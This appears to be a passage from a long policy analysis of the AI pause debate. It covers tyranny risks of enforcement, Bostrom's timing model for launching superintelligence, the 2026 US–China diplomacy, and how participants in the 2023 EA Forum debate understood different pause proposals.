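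The risk that a pause becomes permanent counts against the policy if it has no exit conditions or lets one government stop the pause from ending. The risk also counts against campaigning for a pause, because people who ask for a short one cannot control who later fights to prolong it.

### Whether enforcement could lead to tyranny

Belrose opposed even a global pause that worked. She thought enforcing one would require a global government, which would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, and she considered such tyranny an existential catastrophe in itself. She referred readers to Matthew Barnett's essay for the full argument.

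Matthew Barnett argues that countries would have an incentive to break a pause. Governments have repeatedly failed to close tax havens because each haven gains by undercutting the rest, and a country that developed advanced AI alone would gain far more. He concludes that holding every country to a long pause would probably take a world government, and that creating one might mean war with countries that refused to join.

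The authorities would also have to watch more and more people as the cost of training AI fell. Matthew Barnett calculates from an estimate of the human brain's computing power that training human-level AI may eventually take only about 10^24 FLOP, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. Computing power has halved in price every two to three years since 1945, so a ban that raised the cost of chips elevenfold might gain only about a decade. Better algorithms come from small experiments and published papers, so stopping them would mean restricting what people may write. He thinks that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, and that the distrust it created could outlast the pause.

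Matthew Barnett would accept such a state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but in 2023 he considered the evidence for such a catastrophe abstract. The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 make the danger less abstract, though they do not show that a catastrophe is imminent.

One reader called global totalitarianism extremely unlikely, arguing that people and governments would abandon a pause before accepting it. Matthew Barnett replied that about 26% of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. Even if the reader is right, a long pause would still collapse if governments refused the powers needed to maintain it.

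Whether stricter verification makes tyranny more likely depends on what inspectors watch. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit nuclear plants, install cameras and seals, and account for uranium and plutonium. In countries that have accepted additional rules, they can also visit other sites at short notice. Finke notes that governments had never voluntarily given an international body so much control, and that they did so because they feared nuclear war. More than half a century of these inspections has not led to a world government.

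Inspections of chip factories and large data centres would be similar in kind to IAEA inspections and would affect relatively few companies. They would be more intrusive for the great powers, however, because a verified halt would open American and Chinese data centres to inspectors. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear-armed states it recognises, which include the United States and China, to accept IAEA inspections.

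The nuclear comparison is much less reassuring about bans on research. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without uranium or plutonium, however good the design, so inspectors can concentrate on the material. With AI, better algorithms keep shrinking the clusters that inspectors must find, so inspectors would also have to monitor researchers. American law has treated information on nuclear weapon design as secret since 1946, even when a private person produces it, which is a precedent for restricting knowledge in a democracy. But far more people use and publish AI methods, mostly for work unrelated to weapons.

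The danger therefore depends more on how long a pause lasts and how much it restricts research than on how well inspectors check data centres. A six-month halt needs hardly any new powers, and the hardwired pause would rely mostly on controlling factories. The objection applies fully to a treaty that bans research for decades. Its drafters could reduce the danger by using software that shows inspectors only suspicious experiments, and by giving the monitoring powers an expiry date separate from the pause's.

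Weak rules can also concentrate power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that a pause that exempts national security could push AI work into the military, where there is less democratic oversight and more risk of an AI-assisted coup. An international ban that also bound the armed forces could avoid this. But he thinks tight global enforcement could itself lead towards a totalitarian system, and would make a permanent ban more likely because development could not continue anywhere.

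The tyranny objection is a reason to oppose a pause policy, especially a research ban with no end date. It is a weaker reason to oppose campaigning for a pause, since legislatures could reject the most dangerous powers and still adopt the rest.

### What people lose by waiting

About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom thinks that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, and he compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition. In his paper, he considers only the interests of people who are already alive and leaves those of future generations for later work.

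Suppose that the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

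(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would be 33%.

Waiting makes sense if safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and λ the rate at which research reduces the risk. In Bostrom's timing model, life expectancy is highest if people wait until the risk has fallen to:

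p* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + λ)

If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, λ is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, and p* is about 19%. With faster progress it pays to wait for a lower risk:

| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Launch when the risk falls to | Best wait if the risk today is 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
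| 50% | 3% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If safety research progressed 10% a year, a ten-year pause, such as the hardwired one, would be the best choice if the risk today were about 53%. At that rate, no starting risk would justify a pause longer than about 16 years. In this model, a pause of several decades makes sense only if the risk is very high and safety research is very slow.

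Bostrom also models a pause that starts once the dangerous system exists. He assumes that safety research would then go much faster at first, because researchers could study the system itself and use it to help them. In one scenario, where the system is five years away, the best pause once it arrives is nine months if the risk today is 20%, and 1.3 years if it is 50%. This favours late pauses such as Plan A's over an early halt. But safety research may not speed up as he assumes, and a late pause may start too late.

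In another of Bostrom's models, researchers test the system repeatedly and launch it only when the results are good enough. In a similar scenario, repeated testing lengthens the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and cuts the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. His models therefore support ending a pause based on evidence instead of on a fixed date, if governments would act on the results.

The results depend heavily on how much people value the distant future. If they value each year of life 3% less than the one before, the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to about 44%. The results also depend on who decides, because old and sick people would gain most from an early launch, while young and healthy people can wait longer. An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), found that accepting a risk of a few percent could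 easily be rational for humanity, and that selfish people who wanted to survive should accept even more.

The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects most strongly to Bostrom's omission of future generations, whom Haggstrom and many other people care about. According to Matthew Barnett, Bostrom himself argued two decades ago that a delay of more than ten million years could be justified if it reduced existential risk by one percentage point. That conclusion has weaknesses too, since it treats living people as replaceable and gives the far future as much weight as the present. The best delay can therefore be anything from months to millions of years, depending on the moral assumptions.

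Haggstrom also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of everyone dying in 2030 for a chance of living to 1,000. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. Bostrom does write that his calculations do not by themselves support any particular policy.

Even Bostrom's model strongly supports short delays if they make AI much safer. In it, a one-year pause raises the average person's chance of dying before the benefits arrive by about 2.5 percentage points, so the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than that. In Gan's simulation, a unilateral 12-month pause lowers the risk of catastrophe by 51 percentage points, although Gan assumed that safety research would be very productive. Much of the disagreement is thus about how much a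 year of research can improve safety.

A pause can do less harm if it allows other medical progress. In Bostrom's five-year scenario with a 50% risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years if death rates fall to 1/1,400 before the launch. He thinks specialised AI might contribute to such a fall. Letting people keep using existing models, and exempting medical AI as the MIRI draft does, would therefore reduce the harm of a long pause. The remaining harm counts against a pause in proportion to its length, but it is not a separate objection to campaigning for one, because a failed campaign delays nothing.

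### Whether governments would agree

Shulman fears that a campaign for a strong treaty might produce a weak or one-sided pause instead. Someone can make this objection and still think the treaty itself would be good.

Bostrom lists ways a campaign for a pause could do harm without achieving one. If nobody heeds the warnings and no catastrophe follows, people may ignore later warnings. Companies and officials may unite against safety researchers, and the attention could convince governments that AI is a strategic prize worth racing for. But he also expects some benefits, such as more money for safety research, offered as an easier alternative to a pause.

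American policy in late 2026 gives the objection considerable support. In late September, President Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its main terms are internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and none of these measures limits how capable a model may become. The auditors could still be useful later, since any pause would need outsiders who know what happens inside the companies.

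On 25 September, after Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the US government announced a US-China channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", whose next exchange was due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Neither itself limits development, and Nautilus reported that both governments had so far refused to slow the training of new models.

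Nuclear history suggests that talks can lead to limits, but doesn't show how quickly. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963 and within two months agreed to ban above-ground tests. They did not limit missile defences until 1972. President Kennedy had put the chance of the crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Neither Washington nor Beijing has yet acted as if AI posed so large a danger, though a serious incident could change this.

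Gan's simulation gives a rough idea of when a campaign is worth the risk. Compared with a race, a 24-month mutual pause lowers risk by 73 points, while a monthly risk cap in the United States alone raises it by 17. A campaign that could produce either would do more good than harm unless the cap were more than about four times as likely as the pause. The true odds are unknown, but a ratio of four to one seems plausible given the positions of the two governments. But the cap is the worst unilateral rule in the simulation, and a unilateral pause with plenty of safety research would reduce the risk.

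Campaigners disagree about whether to ask for more than they want. One reader of Matthew Barnett's essay called an indefinite pause the wrong goal but thought advocating one did more good than harm. Barnett replied that people should be very suspicious of any argument for promoting a bad policy for its side effects.

A campaign can reduce the risk that only one side pauses by asking states for a conditional pause, like the one Anthropic proposed between laboratories. Any major power could then prevent the pause by refusing to join. Campaigners can also start with steps that are useful without a treaty, such as registering chips and developing better inspection tools.

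The objection that governments won't adopt a pause applies mainly to campaigning for one, because a treaty that nobody signs neither slows AI nor causes a backlash of its own. It also applies to the policy itself if governments are likely to adopt a pause and then abandon it. For example, if a treaty allowed chips to accumulate, the race that followed its collapse could be faster than the one it interrupted.

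## Whether critics and advocates meant the same policy

A critic who expects a one-sided pause and an advocate who wants a treaty can argue while judging different policies. The 2023 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum is useful for checking how often this happened, because most contributors described the pause they had in mind. The forum is a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. According to EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, the first three essays appeared within 18 minutes of one another on 16 September, and most of the others followed over the next nine days.

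Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, summarised the debate in October. He found some agreement that in a successful pause, governments would ban models trained with more compute than a threshold such as GPT-4's, monitor powerful chips at home and refuse to sell them to countries that did not join. But he sorted the participants' positions into five categories: a pause of fixed length, a pause just before dangerous AI arrives, a pause until a regulator is ready, a total stop and no pause. The organisers could not find anyone to defend the six-month pause in the open letter, although many participants had signed it. Alexander thought people had signed to support various stronger positions.

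### The pauses that contributors had in mind

Seven contributors judged a fairly definite policy, and some judged several. Manheim set out his views in *What's in a Pause?*, Belrose in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, and Matthew Barnett in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. Larsen (2023), in *Policy ideas for mitigating AI risk*, described the regulator that his team at the Center for AI Policy wanted Congress to create. MIRI's Rob Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, answered Manheim from the side of people who want a much longer stop. Elmore argued for public campaigning, and an anonymous researcher at a major AI company rated several kinds of pause separately.

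| Contributor | Whom the pause binds | What it stops | Who enforces it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manheim | Major countries and international companies | Dangerous types of model; from 2025, any system larger than GPT-4 that an international body has not reviewed | National governments, then an international regulator | For, but against a unilateral halt or an immediate temporary pause |
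| Belrose | One or more Western countries | Models stronger than GPT-4, but not better chips | National governments, with much evasion | Against |
| Belrose | Every country | The same | Probably a global government | Against |
| Matthew Barnett | Every country | Advanced AI, for over ten years with no fixed end | Probably a world government | Against; uncertain about a brief pause |
| Larsen | AI companies | Only the largest training runs or releases | Not specified | Little use by itself |
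| Larsen | The United States first, then other countries | Models that could cause a catastrophe | A regulator with licences, chip tracking and emergency powers | For |
| Bensinger | Every country | Large training runs, for decades | Governments | For; also welcomes voluntary and unilateral halts |
| Elmore | Every country | Frontier models, until it is safe to proceed | Governments, through chip supply and monitoring | For |
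| Anonymous researcher | Developers whose models reach a danger threshold | More capable models, until the developer shows that the risk will not arise | Regulators, using standard tests | For |
| Anonymous researcher | All developers | Models above a fixed compute limit | Regulators | Worse than a pause that depends on tests |
| Anonymous researcher | Every country | All progress towards human-level AI, except in one monitored government project | Governments acting together | Probably the best outcome, but unrealistic |

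Quintin Pope, another contributor, does not fit the table because he cared less about how fast AI develops than about who controls it. He opposed rules that would concentrate AI in a few supposedly safer companies and would have supported rules that helped small labs catch up.

Manheim, Bensinger and Elmore all wanted a pause that covered every major country. The list of harms at the end of Belrose's essay assumed a pause in the West alone, which she thought governments were more likely to adopt.

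Belrose and Larsen largely agreed about a training-only pause, and both expected AI capabilities to jump when it ended. Larsen estimated that the compute needed to build dangerous AI was falling 2.5-fold each year while the compute available to laboratories was growing fourfold, so laboratories were getting closer to the danger point by a factor of ten each year. Stopping only the largest runs would leave both trends in place. Belrose saw the expected jump as a reason not to pause, while Larsen concluded that regulation should be set up first, beginning in the United States. He wanted an international body to follow, which would keep lowering the amount of compute that anyone could hold without monitoring.

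Two safety researchers who were not campaigning for a pause also judged one by its design. Karnofsky wrote in *We're Not Ready* that he would consider a pause bad if it rested on executive orders that the next president would probably cancel, was poorly enforced and did not cover chips and algorithms, though he was not confident in this. Paul Christiano supported the companies' own policies on when to stop, but wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that a lasting, global and well-enforced pause that included hardware would reduce the risk further. He also expected it to have major downsides.

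### How participants misread one another

Alexander wrote that most contributors "posted their manifesto and went home". The main exception was the long comment thread under Belrose's essay, where Manheim accused her of attacking a straw man. He said she had argued against a temporary pause in a few countries, when he had proposed national rules that would lead to an international agreement. He was annoyed because she had been able to read his essay a week before the debate.

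Belrose answered that calling a pause a stop-gap does not guarantee that a global one will follow, and that people have to judge what happens if it doesn't. Manheim's own plan gives her argument some support. He wanted every country to pass a law at once banning unreviewed systems larger than GPT-4, starting in 2025. If only a few Western countries had passed such laws, and no international body had existed by 2025 to review the systems, the result would have looked much like the pause Belrose described.

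Manheim replied that it matters how a treaty falls short. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly worked, he said. The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which states renounced war, failed to prevent it but still changed how states treated it. He could not think of many negotiations that had made matters worse.

Even a sympathetic reader, the anonymous researcher, misread Manheim's plan as an unconditional pause starting right away. Manheim replied that he had proposed a pause that would start in about two years and last until there was a treaty. But in the thread with Belrose he had written both that none of his immediate steps was a pause and that he wanted governments to act immediately to stop larger and more dangerous models. *Pause* was a poor name for a plan that began with reporting rules and ended with an international licensing system. The post *Deconfusing Pauses* later suggested separating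 a long-term moratorium, which would need unprecedented cooperation between states, from slowing AI, which one government can do through ordinary regulation.

Critics were misread too. In June 2025 a forum user cited Shulman as someone who thought a pause would increase overall risk. Elmore replied in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* that Shulman had recently told her he meant unilateral pauses, which fits his support for an international agreement. She added that she still partly disagreed with him about unilateral pauses, although PauseAI does not campaign for them.

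### Supporters who disagreed about the same pause

The dispute was about more than the meaning of "pause." Manheim and Bensinger both wanted a long global moratorium, but they disagreed about nearly every measure short of one.

Manheim thought a voluntary six-month pause was more of a distraction than a serious proposal. Bensinger called it an obviously good idea that did not go far enough. He said that if a proposal really stopped progress towards AI smarter than people, it would have to be unusual for him to prefer the status quo. Manheim also thought that if one company stopped alone, its announcement would not be credible, but Bensinger thought a concrete and detailed statement from a company like DeepMind could easily make him 75% confident that it had stopped, though probably not 95%.

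Manheim then wrote that he agreed with Belrose about temporary pauses, because companies would keep preparing during one and jump ahead when it ended. Bensinger replied that if smarter-than-human AI was three years away, nobody would learn to control it in time, with or without a sudden jump. He added that even if a two-year pause delayed AI by only six months, governments would have six more months to step in.

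To illustrate the difference, Manheim supposed that people have a 50% chance of controlling AI after three years of steady progress, but only a 10% chance after a two-year pause and 18 rushed months. The pause then delays dangerous AI by six months and lowers the chance of control by 40 percentage points. Someone who puts the two chances at 0.05% and 0.01% gives up almost no chance of control by pausing, and may well prefer the extra six months. Manheim did not see how anyone could be that sure of disaster.

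They disagreed about the catch-up objection for the same reason. Manheim opposed unilateral halts partly because they help the least responsible developers. Bensinger thought this hardly mattered, since he did not expect even the most responsible companies to be able to control such a system.

### Alexander's dialogue and the advocates of acting alone

In Alexander's 2026 satirical dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, the supporter wants the United States to negotiate a pause with China that each country could verify. The two governments would agree in advance on what would trigger and end the pause, and people could keep using existing models. The opponent keeps replying that China will win if America pauses alone. The supporter himself raises the better objections, such as that China might refuse, or sign and then cheat.

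Alexander insists that "almost nobody wants a unilateral pause". As evidence, he quotes PauseAI, which asks for an international treaty that China would also sign, and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes in his book that the goal is not for one country to stop and fall behind. He also cites David Krueger, a speaker at recent protests, who wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause, followed by the United States and China and then the rest of the world.

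These quotations show what some leading campaigners ask for. Neither they nor Alexander's satire is evidence of how often critics make the same mistake as the opponent in the satire. Some of Alexander's readers called the opponent a straw man, and others said they had come across the argument in almost the same words.

The supporter's claim is also too broad. Bensinger welcomed unilateral halts in 2023, and Elmore was open to them in 2025. The AI Futures Project's plans of August 2026 would slow American companies without waiting for China. The EA Forum's *AI moratorium* lists a bill from early September, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, that would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, which would not need China's consent. Critics who warn against pausing alone are therefore answering a real proposal, as long as they don't attribute it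 to PauseAI or Krueger.

One reader of the dialogue pointed out that asking for a mutual pause leaves open what advocates would do if China refused. The reader suspected that many would pause anyway, since people who believe that anyone who builds superintelligence will kill everyone seem to have little reason to care who else is building it. That is roughly Bensinger's position. It isn't Yudkowsky's, judging by the passage Alexander quotes, and Krueger's sequence has no step in which America stops alone. Lifland would pause first but resume if China insisted on racing. When advocates don't say what they would do, it is easier for critics to assume the worst answer.

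### When everyone judges the same treaty

Manheim, Bensinger and Elmore would favour a pause that bound every major power and included inspections. The anonymous researcher rated a very similar policy best of all, and Larsen wanted to build the capacity for a long pause. Belrose and Matthew Barnett would still object, Barnett mainly if the pause were indefinite. Specifying the policy therefore removes much of the 2023 disagreement. If the policy is instead a pause by one country, Manheim sides with Belrose against Bensinger.

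Belrose added a note to her essay because readers kept missing that she opposed both the pause she expected and an ideal global one. In the comments, she estimated a 1–2% chance that humanity would lose everything through a technical failure of alignment, and a roughly 30–40% chance of tyranny if a global pause worked.

If permanent tyranny is as bad as extinction and a global pause has no other effects, the pause is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than it raises the chance of tyranny. On Belrose's figures, even a pause that removed all the AI danger would lower the chance of catastrophe by at most two percentage points and raise the chance of tyranny by at least 30. Alexander puts the chance of AI destroying the world at 20%, which would still not justify a pause if he accepted her estimate of tyranny. He doesn't, because he expects global treaties to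 fail by going unsigned or not working. If a pause raised the chance of tyranny by one point, Alexander should favour it as long as it removed more than a twentieth of the AI danger, while Belrose, even at her highest estimate of that danger, 2%, would need it to remove more than half.

Her estimate also depends on what enforces the pause. Manheim asked whether she meant a new world body with military powers or an ordinary treaty with inspectors. She thought an ordinary treaty might be enough, but that global government would very likely be necessary. So "an ideal global pause" could still mean either policy, and a critic could accept the treaty while fearing the world body.

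Another commenter, Gerald Monroe, thought the question was academic. He offered to bet up to $1,000 that nobody could name a powerful, profitable or militarily useful technology that governments had effectively banned in the past 150 years. Manheim named human cloning and CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer. Monroe wanted governments to track large clusters of AI chips and audit what ran on them, without any pause. Manheim also wanted governments to start by monitoring AI systems, so the two agreed on much of the first step but disagreed about whether a ban could follow.

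Afterwards Manheim wrote that Monroe had convinced him a full moratorium would be harder to get than he had argued, and that Belrose had convinced him most of the disagreement came from differing predictions rather than values. People who were optimistic about alignment opposed a pause, and he thought most pessimists would accept evidence that a particular system was safe.

People can also agree on a policy's wording and still imagine different policies. Larsen's regulator would decide which training runs were safe. Zach Stein-Perlman, a fellow contributor, commented that everything depended on how well the regulator made those decisions, and suspected that some arguments about the proposal were really about the regulator. Another reader feared that effective altruists or large technology companies would dominate it. Stein-Perlman suggested that Larsen give an example limit, such as a ban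 on language models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues later put that limit in their draft treaty, so critics have less need to guess what it would prohibit.

More detailed proposals have drawn more precise criticism. Davidson took the AI Futures Project's verified agreement largely as written and asked what would happen to the chips if the agreement collapsed. Some readers of Alexander's dialogue also addressed the mutual pause directly. One argued that unless the pause covered chip factories as well as training, China would use the time to catch up in hardware. A treaty that limits chip production could address this objection.

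Another reader's objection is harder to answer by redrafting. Both governments would want to keep the option of cheating, so their negotiators might deliberately write weak inspection rules. Development would then move into secret state programmes, and outside safety researchers would have to work on models increasingly unlike the newest ones.

Amodei's case against a full pause would partly hold even under a treaty. Only one of his reasons, the fear that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, depends on who signs. That reason is much weaker if inspectors can check that China keeps to the same limits.
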